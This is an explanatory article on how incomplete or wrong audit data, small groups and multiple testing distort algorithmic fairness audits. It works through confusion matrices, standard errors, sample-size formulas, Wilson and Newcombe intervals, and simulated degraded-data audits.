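# How poor data quality distorts algorithmic fairness audits, and how to correct for it

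## What a fairness audit measures and where its data can fail

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system, such as a program that scores loan applicants or screens résumés, treats groups of people differently. The auditor takes records of people the system has assessed, sorts them by race, sex or another protected characteristic, and compares rates between the groups, such as how often each group gets a favorable prediction or how often the system is wrong about its members. A difference in one of these rates between two groups is called a gap. If the records are incomplete or wrong, the auditor can find a gap that does not exist, miss one that does, or mistake which group has the higher rate.

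The law requires some audits. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the calculations for the audit.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls an audit first-party if the developer runs it, second-party if the developer pays a contractor to run it, and third-party if the auditor has no contractual tie to the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) instead defines a second-party audit as one by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying the system, or by someone the counterparty hires. It also says that the conventional meaning of "audit" excludes investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits. Under New York's test of independence, the auditor cannot have used, built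 or distributed the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The test does not mention who pays for the audit.

An auditor's access to the original files matters for data quality. A developer can look up a missing value in them, while an outsider mostly has to work with the data provided. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recounts that the news organization ProPublica used a public records request to get the records for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

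Experimental evidence gives some reason to worry more about data than about access to the system's inner workings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries and larger estimating networks helped more than access to the classifiers' internal layers did. The classifiers had five inputs each and ran on synthetic data with correct group labels, so this is evidence about the quantity of data, not its quality, which a larger dataset often does not improve.

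### The audit as a table

Audit data, the records from which the auditor computes gaps, fit in a table with one row per person and four kinds of column:

- the inputs, meaning the facts the system used, such as income;
- the prediction, either a score or a yes/no answer;
- the outcome label, the recorded fact that shows whether the prediction was right, such as whether the person repaid a loan;
- the group label, the person's recorded race, sex or other protected characteristic.

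Aequitas, a software toolkit for bias audits, takes a table much like this one. It requires a score, at least one group attribute and, "for error-based metrics only", an outcome label. It does not require the audited system's inputs, which an auditor needs only when nobody supplies the predictions and she has to run the system herself.

Suppose a lender tests a loan-scoring system on 10,000 past borrowers, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. All of them received loans, so the lender knows who repaid. The share of a group that repaid is its base rate, which is 50% in both groups. A positive prediction means the system would approve the loan. In both groups, it approves 80% of the people who repaid and 20% of those who did not. These figures are unrealistically simple, but they make every true gap between the groups zero, so any gap that appears after the data is corrupted comes from the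 corruption.

Counting people by prediction and outcome gives each group a confusion matrix:

| | A: repaid | A: did not repay | B: repaid | B: did not repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive prediction | 3,200 (true positives) | 800 (false positives) | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false positives) |
| Negative prediction | 800 (false negatives) | 3,200 (true negatives) | 200 (false negatives) | 800 (true negatives) |
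| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The basic rates follow from these eight numbers. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 4,000 / 8,000 = 50% | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% |
| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 3,200 / 4,000 = 80% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
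| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 800 / 4,000 = 20% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 3,200 / 4,000 = 80% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |

In the example, a "positive" outcome is good for the borrower, but in a system that predicts default it is bad, so false positives and false negatives swap meanings. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion.

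### Comparing the groups

Demographic parity means equal selection rates. The demographic parity gap is group A's selection rate minus group B's, here 50% − 50% = 0. With more than two groups, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest. Goyal and colleagues use the gap's absolute value. Keeping the sign is safer when the data are suspect, because bad records can make a disadvantage for one group look like a disadvantage for the other.

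The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. New York's rule uses this measure and calls it the "impact ratio". In DCWP's worked example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. A ratio below 0.8 would breach the "80 percent rule" from American discrimination law. The ratio can give quite a different impression from the gap between selection rates. Rates of 50% and 40% have a ratio of 0.8 and a gap of 10 percentage points, while rates of 5% and 4% have the same ratio but a gap of one point.

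Equalized odds is a demand about errors. It holds when both groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, and Tomar measures departures from it by whichever of these two gaps is larger:

Equalized-odds gap = max( |TPR of A − TPR of B| , |FPR of A − FPR of B| )

In one of their case studies, Zaccour and colleagues average the two signed differences. The drawback is that a difference in one direction can cancel a difference in the other.

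Calibration concerns scores. A score is calibrated by group if, for every score value r and every group g,

P(outcome occurs, given score r and group g) = r

so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in group A and 70% repay in group B. A yes/no prediction has no such scale, and the nearest counterpart is equality of predictive values between the groups.

The running example meets all of these conditions at once, which is possible because the base rates are equal. If only 30% of group B had repaid, the same system with the same error rates would have approved 480 of the 600 who repaid and 280 of the 1,400 who did not. Its selection rate for group B would be 38% and its positive predictive value 63%, compared with 50% and 80% for group A. *Classification* gives a general proof that equal error rates and equal predictive values cannot both hold when base rates differ and the system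 makes any false positives. Even with perfect data, an auditor will therefore usually find a gap on some measure, so she has to choose beforehand which measure matters for the decision at hand.

### Which columns each measure needs

Selection rates use the prediction and the group label. True-positive rates, false-positive rates and calibration also use the outcome label. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) similarly distinguishes criteria based only on decisions from those that compare errors.

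Suppose a clerk records 200 of group B's 800 true positives as people who did not repay. Group B's true-positive rate appears to fall from 80% to 75% (600 of 800), and its false-positive rate appears to rise from 20% to 33% (400 of 1,200). The equalized-odds gap is now 13 points, or about 4 on the averaged version, because the two differences have opposite signs. The selection rate is still 50%, because the error moved people from TP to FP and the selection rate depends only on the sum of the two. Errors in the outcome column therefore cannot change the demographic parity gap of a system whose predictions are already fixed.

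This is a reason to prefer the selection-rate gap when nobody trusts the outcomes. Zaccour and colleagues chose it for their recidivism case study because of the racial bias historically associated with police re-arrests. But the gap misses errors in who gets selected. If the lender's system had approved half of group B at random, the selection rates would still match, while group B's true-positive rate would drop to 50% and its false-positive rate would climb to 50%. *Classification* describes a similar case, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The second group's hires then perform worse, which leaves that group with a bad track record.

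Every measure needs group labels, so an auditor can't avoid errors in them by choosing a different measure. If a clerk mislabels 200 approved members of group B as group A, group A's selection rate becomes 4,200 / 8,200, or 51.2%, group B's becomes 800 / 1,800, or 44.4%, and the auditor reports a gap of nearly 7 points. If the clerk had mislabeled a random selection of group B instead, the gap would have stayed at about zero, but only because the two groups have the same selection rate in this example. Where a real gap exists, random mislabeling mixes the groups and shrinks the measured gap.

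### Faults in training data and faults in audit data

Wrong outcome labels can still affect the selection rate if the developer trained the system on them, because the system then learns something different and approves different people. Unlike faults in the training data, faults in the audit data don't change the system, only the auditor's measurements of it.

Researchers often study flaws in either the training data or the audit data, but not both, and their results are easy to misapply. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed some or all members of disadvantaged groups from training data in some runs and flipped their labels in others. They concluded that underrepresentation in training does less harm than the literature assumes and that wrong labels do more. But they measured every gap on intact test data that still included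 the disadvantaged group, so their result doesn't apply to an audit whose own data contains few members of that group. Tomar's experiments are similarly limited because they hide group labels while the system is trained and adjusted but keep them complete for the evaluation.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped test labels while keeping the model fixed, then flipped training labels while keeping the test set fixed. They found the smallest group more sensitive to the flipped labels in both tests.

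The training data and the audit data often share the same fault. A developer who trains on part of a file and audits with the rest carries the file's errors into both. If the file understates how many people in group B repaid, the system learns to refuse people in that group, and many of those refusals then look correct in the audit data. When an audit is meant to help choose between models, Aequitas's documentation asks for predictions made after the system was built, not for the data it trained on. That is sensible, but it doesn't help if the newer records come from the same faulty source.

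### Random error, systematic error and missing values

Epidemiologists constantly rely on the distinction between random and systematic error. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, more data reduce random error, but systematic error would be present even in an infinitely large study.

In the running example, missing records can distort the selection-rate gap more than chance does. If the lender drew a fresh 10,000 borrowers from the same population, chance alone would typically move the gap about 1.25 points from zero. (The standard error is the square root of 0.25/8,000 + 0.25/2,000.) With a million borrowers in the same proportions, it would be about 0.125 points. But if the lender's archive has lost the records of a fifth of the people in group B whom the system approved, group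 B's selection rate becomes 800 / 1,800, or 44.4%, and the gap is 5.6 points. Using a million borrowers from the same archive would make the margin of error much narrower but leave the false gap at about 5.6 points.

Missing values can cause either kind of problem, depending on why they are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the usual classification of these reasons in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, on the website of the statistician Stef van Buuren, explains it mostly using the example of a weighing scale.

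- **Missing completely at random:** every value has the same chance of being lost. The scale's batteries run out, and some readings are gone through bad luck. The auditor has less data and more random error, but no systematic error.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of loss depends only on facts that are on record. The scale skips more readings on a soft surface than on a hard one, and somebody wrote down the surface. The name is misleading, since the losses do follow a pattern, but the auditor can allow for it by comparing like with like.
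- **Missing not at random:** the chance of loss depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. People with weak opinions answer opinion polls less often, so the poll overstates how strongly the public feels. A lender has the same problem if borrowers with low incomes leave the income box blank.

Recorded values can be wrong as well as absent, and for an audit it matters whether they are wrong equally often in each group. Error whose rate differs between groups is called differential error, and it can distort results in either direction. EFSA gives the example of a lung cancer study in which patients and healthy people remember their past smoking with different accuracy. Ceccon and colleagues give examples closer to the systems that auditors examine. Policing that concentrates on poorer neighborhoods skews crime records against Black Americans, and patients with poor access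 to care have undiagnosed illnesses.

The clerk who misrecorded a quarter of group B's true positives committed a differential error, because it affected only group B. If he had also misrecorded a quarter of group A's, both groups would show a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 33%. Both rates would be wrong, but the gap between the groups would still be zero, only because their base rates are equal. If group B's base rate were 30%, its measured false-positive rate would be 26%, and the same error in both groups would produce a 7-point gap in false-positive rates.

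## How many people an audit needs

Random error shrinks as the sample grows, so an auditor can plan for it before she requests records. She has to decide how small a gap she wants to be able to detect, and work out how much a measured gap is likely to differ from the true one at a given sample size.

### The standard error of a gap

A true-positive rate is an average. Give each borrower who repaid a 1 if the system approved them and a 0 if it did not, and the mean of those numbers is the group's true-positive rate. If the true rate is p, one such number has a variance of p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent ones has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variance of a difference between two independent means is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the gap, roughly the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is the square root of that sum:

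SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

For a selection rate, n is the number of people in the group. For a true-positive rate, n is only the number with the outcome, and for a false-positive rate, only the number without it.

Suppose the lender from the running example hands over a random 2,000 of its 10,000 records, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B. Half of each group repaid, so the true-positive rates rest on 800 people in A and 200 in B. Both true rates are 80%, which gives

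SE = √(0.16/800 + 0.16/200) = √0.001 = 3.2 points

The measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap in about 95% of samples, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the measured gap. Even though this system treats the two groups identically, about one sample in five would show a gap of more than 4 points.

Group B supplies four fifths of the variance. Adding a million more borrowers from group A would only lower the standard error to 2.8 points, while adding 200 more repaid loans from group B would lower it to 2.4. The smallest group limits the precision of the comparison, and for error rates that means the group with the fewest people who had the relevant outcome. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its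 true-positive rate had a margin of error of 8 points either way on 711 images of morbidly obese patients, but 11 points on 908 images that showed a lung lesion. By the same formula, these margins imply about 150 enlarged hearts in the smaller set of images and about 80 in the larger one.

### Working backwards to a sample size

An auditor usually calls a gap significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that size, the measured gap falls short half the time. To pass the line in 80% of samples, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n, the number of people with the outcome in each group, gives

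n = 2.8² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / δ²

To detect a 5-point gap between true-positive rates of around 80%, an auditor needs 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,000, people with the outcome in each group. If only 20% of people have the outcome, the auditor needs about 5,000 people per group.

| Gap to detect | People with the outcome, per group | Everyone, per group, at a 20% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
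| 10 points | 250 | 1,250 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 31,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 126,000 |

An audit needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large. Comparing selection rates takes fewer people than comparing error rates, because a selection rate uses everyone in the group and an error rate uses only those with a given outcome. Detecting a 5-point gap between selection rates near 50% takes about 1,570 people per group.

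*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a model that predicts income from American census data. The model gave a positive prediction to 44% of white respondents and 35% of Black respondents, and an audit needs 855 people in total to detect that gap. The gap in true-positive rates was larger, at 11 points, but detecting it requires 1,379 people because only those with high incomes count towards it. Detecting a 3-point gap in true-negative rates requires 6,540.

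These totals apply only if the auditor can choose how many people to draw from each group. The best split is in proportion to the standard deviations of the measure in the two groups, which here means nearly equal numbers. But Black respondents made up only 7% of the data, so by the same formula a simple random sample would need about 3,400 people to detect the gap in selection rates, four times as many as when the auditor chooses the split. An auditor who can specify the sample should therefore ask for a fixed number of people from each group and, when measuring error rates, a fixed number with each outcome.

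The formula needs rough values for the rates before anyone has measured them. Singh and colleagues suggest taking these from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot. Asking for more records than the formula gives is also sensible, since some will arrive without an outcome or a group label. The extra records restore the lost precision but don't correct any systematic error.

Estimating a gap precisely takes far more data than detecting one. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated a population where the smaller group made up 20% of people, 20% of each group had the outcome, and the groups' true-positive rates were 95% and 90%. An auditor needed at least 96,000 labeled records to have a 95% chance of measuring that 5-point gap to within one point. (The standard-error formula gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the 90% rate.) They also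 drew repeated samples of 50, 100 and 200 labeled records from four real datasets. In many cases the measured gap was two or three times the true one, and a sizable share of the estimates had the wrong sign.

### The largest gap among many groups

When there are more than two groups, auditors often report the highest rate minus the lowest, as Tomar does for selection rates. This difference is too large on average, even when the estimate of each group's rate is unbiased.

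Suppose an audit covers ten groups, each with 100 borrowers who repaid, and the system's true approval rate for such borrowers is 80% in every group. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points, so some will be high by chance and others low. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 3.08 standard deviations, so an auditor who compares the two extremes should expect a gap of about 12 points even though the groups don't differ. The expected gap would be 4.5 points with two groups and 15 with twenty. New York's impact ratio has a related problem, because its denominator is the highest measured rate, which tends to be too high by chance.

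Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same upward bias affects most summary measures in use, including the largest deviation from the average and the mean absolute deviation. The bias is worst when some groups are very small, which often happens when an auditor combines characteristics. In Adult, a census dataset that researchers often use to test income predictors, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

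For the variance of the rates across groups, they derive the size of the bias exactly. The expected measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. The correction is to subtract the second term:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

In the example with ten groups, the measured variance averages 16 squared points, all of it noise, so subtracting 4² leaves zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to a 1954 method of Cochran's, now common in meta-analysis, and replaces negative results with zero, as is conventional. This reintroduces a slight upward bias because it raises estimates that are too low without lowering those that are too high. The workshop report also warns against comparing uncorrected summaries across different groupings. A system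 can seem to discriminate more by language than by age because the data contain more languages than age bands.

The usual way to compute an interval for a complicated statistic is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. Here the bootstrap makes matters worse because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. The resampled spreads are therefore even wider, and the interval is centered on the wrong value. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers of noise. When they applied it to Adult, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

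### Intervals for small groups

The normal interval, or Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well when every group has at least a few dozen people on each side of the decision. It fails when a measured rate is close to 0% or 100%, because p(1 − p), and therefore the standard error, is then close to zero.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, give some striking examples. They compared the selection rate of various groups in Adult with the rate for everyone else, and computed 95% intervals in several ways (in percentage points):

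| Group | People | Normal | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model apparently selected neither of the two girls, so their measured selection rate is 0% and its estimated variance is zero. The normal interval for the gap therefore reflects only the small uncertainty about everyone else's rate, which makes a 20-point disadvantage look precisely measured even though it is based on two girls. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample of the two girls also has a selection rate of 0%.

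The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate p from which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error at p instead of at the observed rate. For 0 selected out of 2, it runs from 0% to 66%. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson limits of two groups into an interval for their difference. If the lower and upper limits are l and u, and d is the measured gap p_A − p_B, then

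lower limit = d − √( (p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)² )

upper limit = d + √( (u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)² )

For the two girls this gives about −20 to +46 points, close to the Bayesian answer, without needing a prior. In large groups it agrees with the normal interval. It is a sensible default for a gap between two rates, but it does not apply to measures that aren't proportions, such as calibration error. The *meval* toolbox for checking medical-imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses Wilson intervals for rates and offers the bootstrap for everything else. Its "Newcombe" method is a different one, for the area under a curve of error rates.

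All of these intervals assume independent records. If the file contains ten loans to the same borrower, they give the auditor less information than loans to ten different borrowers would, and the intervals will be too narrow unless she treats the borrower as the unit of analysis.

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible beforehand. Ferrara and colleagues' default is a flat prior, which works like adding one selected and one refused person to each group. This keeps the interval suitably wide, but it raises the estimated selection rate for the two girls from zero to one in four, or 25%, which is higher than the rate of about 20% for everyone else. An auditor who reported only the posterior mean would find that the model slightly favored girls, even though it selected neither of them. With priors based on the training data,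 the interval for the girls shrank to between −23.6 and +3.7 points in one version and between −19.5 and 0 in another. With only two girls, the prior largely determines the result, and a prior from the training data can carry over that data's faults.

### Testing many groups

If an auditor tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the system treats them all alike, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent tests. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, limiting only the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It is reasonable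 for a first screening, when someone will look into each flagged group, but less suitable as the basis for a public accusation.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. With 20 tests and the Bonferroni threshold, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 1,900 people with the outcome per group instead of 1,000. It is therefore better to run fewer tests and to choose them before looking at the results. With 20 groups, comparing each one with a single reference takes at most 20 tests, while comparing every pair takes 190. But the definition of the reference varies between tools. Ferrara and colleagues compare young women with everyone else, while Sutariya and Petersen compare them only with people who are neither young nor women. These comparisons can give different gaps, so a report has to state which reference it uses.

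*meval* also lets the user set a minimum group size. Lum and colleagues object to dropping small groups because doing so can further marginalize already marginalized people.

Pooling lets an auditor keep small groups in the audit. She can merge groups, such as several age bands of Black women, or fit a hierarchical model, which assumes that the groups' rates come from a common distribution and pulls each noisy estimate towards the average. Both methods reduce random error by using information from other groups, but they understate the gap when one small group fares much worse than the groups it is pooled with. Auditors often examine intersecting groups to find such gaps, so they should report pooled estimates next to the raw ones.

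### Size-adaptive testing

Many audits use a fixed threshold, such as a gap of 10 points, for groups of every size. Ferrara and colleagues propose a test that adapts to the amount of data. For one group and a 5% significance level, it works as follows:

1. Count the people in four cells: members of the group whom the system selected, members it did not select, and the same two counts for everyone else.
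2. If all four counts are at least 30, divide the gap by its standard error and find the p-value from the normal distribution.
3. If any count is below 30, use the Bayesian method instead. Draw many sets of cell probabilities from the posterior distribution, compute the gap for each set, and take the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval.
4. Report the gap, the interval, and the p-value or its Bayesian counterpart.
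5. Conclude that the system violates demographic parity for this group if the interval excludes zero.

The choice of method depends on the cell counts, not the size of the group, so a group of 500 people with 12 approvals gets the Bayesian test. The cutoff of 30 is a rule of thumb, but moving it changes the results little. Across all groups and 20 random splits of Adult, the procedure found 1,159 violations with a cutoff of 1, 1,118 with a cutoff of 5, and about 1,097 with any cutoff from 20 upwards. The five steps include no correction for multiple tests, so an auditor who runs them on dozens of groups has to add one.

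In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the 10-point threshold flagged one small group in roughly half of the random splits and cleared it in the others. The size-adaptive test gave the same result in every split. In the Adult dataset, it also flagged a large group whose gap was below 10 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the audit. In a large enough group, even a half-point gap is statistically significant, though it may have no practical importance, so the auditor still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

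If a group is too small, no result can be significant. When a system refuses half of all people, it has to refuse at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the test detects a disadvantage. When it refuses 90% of all people, the group must have at least 35 members, even if the system refuses every one of them. If 34 people each face a 90% chance of refusal, all of them will be refused 2.8% of the time, which is just above the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction.

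### When the gap is not significant

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports how often a test detects a known gap. The experiment used synthetic data with a true-positive rate of 85% in a large reference group and 70% in small subgroups. The table compares the share of subgroups whose 15-point gap reached significance over ten runs with the power that the standard-error formula predicts.

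| People with the outcome in the subgroup (approx.) | Predicted | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 11% | 9% |
| 10 | 18% | 23% |
| 30 | 43% | 52% |
| 50 | 64% | 58% |
| 80 | 83% | 85% |
| 120 | 95% | 95% |

The experiment tested the model on its own training records, so new records might give slightly different figures, but the agreement with the formula suggests that the setup isn't unusual. The sizes are numbers of people with the outcome only, so at a base rate of 20%, 120 such people means a subgroup of 600.

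A 15-point gap is large, and with five people the test missed it about nine times out of ten, so finding no significant gap in a small sample is not evidence of parity. Even with the lender's 2,000 records, a true 5-point gap in true-positive rates would reach significance only about a third of the time, and the smallest gap the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting is about 9 points. If she finds no significant gap, she should report this smallest detectable gap along with the interval.

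To support a claim of parity, she has to choose a margin first, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. Singh and colleagues note that internal auditors may prefer this kind of test, which swaps the usual null and alternative hypotheses. With the lender's 2,000 records, the interval extends about 6 points either side of the measured gap, so she couldn't claim parity even if she measured a gap of zero. If the true gap is zero and the rates are near 80%, she needs about 1,350 people with the outcome in each group for an 80% chance of showing parity within that margin.

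*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates flagging, which tests each group individually, from certification, which tests whether the gaps are zero for all groups at once. The distinction is useful, but the procedure certifies a system as fair when the confidence intervals contain zero. A developer can therefore pass more easily by supplying less data, because less data widens the intervals.

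*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows how a small test set could mislead an auditor. An audit of an ordinary model on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, tested about 31 subgroups using 500 of the records and found 0.3 significant gaps in true-positive rates on average. An audit of a COMPAS model tested 35 subgroups using nearly 2,500 records and found 27. The German Credit model may be fairer, but 500 records are too few to establish that. The paper recommends treating subgroups with too little data as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data, pool groups, or look at other evidence, such as which inputs the system uses and how the organization makes its decisions.

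### Using records without outcomes

Auditors often have many records but few outcomes. A hospital, for example, may have a model's score for every patient, while doctors have checked the diagnosis for only a few hundred. The auditor can calculate selection rates from the scores alone. Error rates also require diagnoses, but the unchecked records can still help narrow their confidence intervals.

Suppose the lender knows who repaid for only 400 people in group B but has the system's decisions for a very large number of others like them. From the 400, the auditor learns that 80% of approved borrowers repaid and 20% of refused ones did (all of these borrowers received loans, whatever the system would have decided). From the large file, she learns that the system approves 50% of the group. The true-positive rate is then

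0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The 400 labeled records alone would give the same estimate with a standard error of 2.8 points. Knowing the approval rate almost exactly reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, as if she had nearly 50% more labeled records.

Ji and colleagues developed an early version of this idea in 2020, using the scores as well as the decisions. If a score is calibrated, an unlabeled borrower with a score of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a borrower who repaid. Since scores are often miscalibrated, their method uses the labeled records to fit a curve for each group that converts raw scores into probabilities. A hierarchical model links the groups' curves. The method then applies the curves to the unlabeled records and computes the gap from both sets of records. It repeats this over many plausible curves to get an interval. Its estimates had smaller errors than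 those from labeled data alone, even with as few as 10 labeled records.

If the curve has the wrong shape, the estimated gap can be wrong too. Ji and colleagues prove that the error can be as large as the two groups' average calibration errors combined. Adding unlabeled records does not reduce this part of the error, so the result can be a narrow interval around a wrong answer. Gao and Gronsbell (2025) make this criticism in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* and propose a replacement. They predict the missing outcomes by regression within each group, always including the score and the yes/no decision among the predictors. The predictions then match the real outcomes on average among both the selected and the unselected, so the estimated gap converges on the true one even if the regression is otherwise wrong. In two medical audits, one on health records and one on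 images, the method cut the variance by about half. This narrows the interval by about 30%, as much as doubling the number of labeled records would.

Their guarantee requires the labeled records to be a random sample of all the records. A hospital can arrange this by choosing at random which cases its doctors check. A lender that learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted has no labels for the ones it turned away, so its labeled records aren't a random sample of all applicants.

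## Whether the data supplied are good enough for the audit

An auditor has to work with the data the organization sends, however carefully she plans the sample. The organization may supply fewer records than she asked for, leave out some of the system's inputs, add noise to protect people's privacy, or send only totals. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits with each of these shortcomings to see how much the measured gap changes.

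### Three levels of access

At the lowest level, the auditor receives only a confusion matrix for each group. She can compute selection rates and error rates from these totals, but she can't look for duplicates or missing values, or sort people into different groups. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such totals in 2021, when it examined the tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, but its comparison still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

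At the next level, the auditor has individual records and the system's predictions. The predictions may come with the records, as they did in ProPublica's COMPAS audit, or she may have to generate them by running the system herself.

An auditor who has individual records but no predictions has to build a copy of the system. Zaccour and colleagues assume she knows the model's type and settings. She trains a model of that type on 70% of her records and measures the gap on the other 30%. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, did something similar in 2023 with the family allowance fund's fraud-detection algorithm, testing its replica on invented people. The measured gap is the copy's, and the original may behave differently if it was trained on different data.

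An auditor who can query the system should ask for scores as well as yes/no answers. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, 2026) studied audits that keep adding queries until the evidence supports either compliance or a violation. Richer outputs greatly reduced the number of queries needed for some fairness measures, but helped little when the gap was close to the permitted limit. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the system's internal layers added little when estimating gaps, but did help to check that the answers were genuine. In their simulation, the developer sometimes returned the system's answer for a different person, and an auditor who saw only yes/no predictions did no better than chance at detecting this.

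### The simulated audits

Zaccour and colleagues used two public datasets. The first covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. The system predicts who will reoffend within three years, and the auditor compares Black and white parolees. The second covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State. Here the system predicts who has public health insurance, and the auditor compares white people with a combined group of Black people and Native Americans.

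The researchers trained each system on a random 70% of the records and audited it with the other 30%, about 7,750 people in Georgia and 66,500 in New York. They did this for 100 random splits, with 500 bootstrap resamples for each. They used the resulting 95% interval for the gap, the baseline interval, as a proxy for the true answer. They then degraded the audit data and measured the gap again.

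An auditor with degraded data can reach the correct conclusion, raise a false alarm, miss a real gap, or report a gap in the wrong direction. Most of the study's figures, though, give the share of estimates that fell inside the baseline interval, averaged here over both datasets, small and large gaps, and three fairness measures:

| Fault in the audit data | Using the system's predictions | Using a copy of the system |
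| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample cut to 30% | 68% | 69% |
| Sample cut to 3% | 22% | 23% |
| Least important input removed | 60% | 25% |
| Six least important inputs removed | 26% | 24% |
| 1% of key values missing in one group | 72% | 25% |
| 5% of key values missing in one group | 37% | 26% |
| 20% of key values missing in one group | 6% | 21% |
| Synthetic data, depending on the generator | 4–9% | 6–12% |

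Neither system had a large racial gap, so the researchers created one by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. This affects several of the results.

### Smaller samples

Random error explains most of the loss from cutting the sample. With 30% of the records, the standard error is 1.83 times as large, so the full sample's 95% interval extends only 1.07 of the new standard errors on either side. About 72% of estimates from the smaller samples should fall inside it, close to the 68% in the study. For a sample cut to 3%, the same calculation gives 27%, compared with 22% in the study.

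An estimate can leave the baseline interval without changing the auditor's conclusion. Even 30% of the New York audit data covers about 20,000 people, so by the standard-error formula the baseline interval for the selection-rate gap extends less than one percentage point either side. A one-point move in the estimate therefore counts as a failure. In Georgia, where the interval extends about two points either side, the same move would usually pass.

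Reversed gaps are more serious. When the true selection-rate gap was −7 points, the estimated gap had the wrong sign in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. An auditor with one of those samples would have concluded that the parole system slightly disadvantaged white people when it actually disadvantaged Black people. For a single fixed system, the standard-error formula predicts the wrong sign in only about 1% and 5% of samples, respectively. The study's figures are probably higher because they combine 100 separately trained systems and include noise from bootstrapping.

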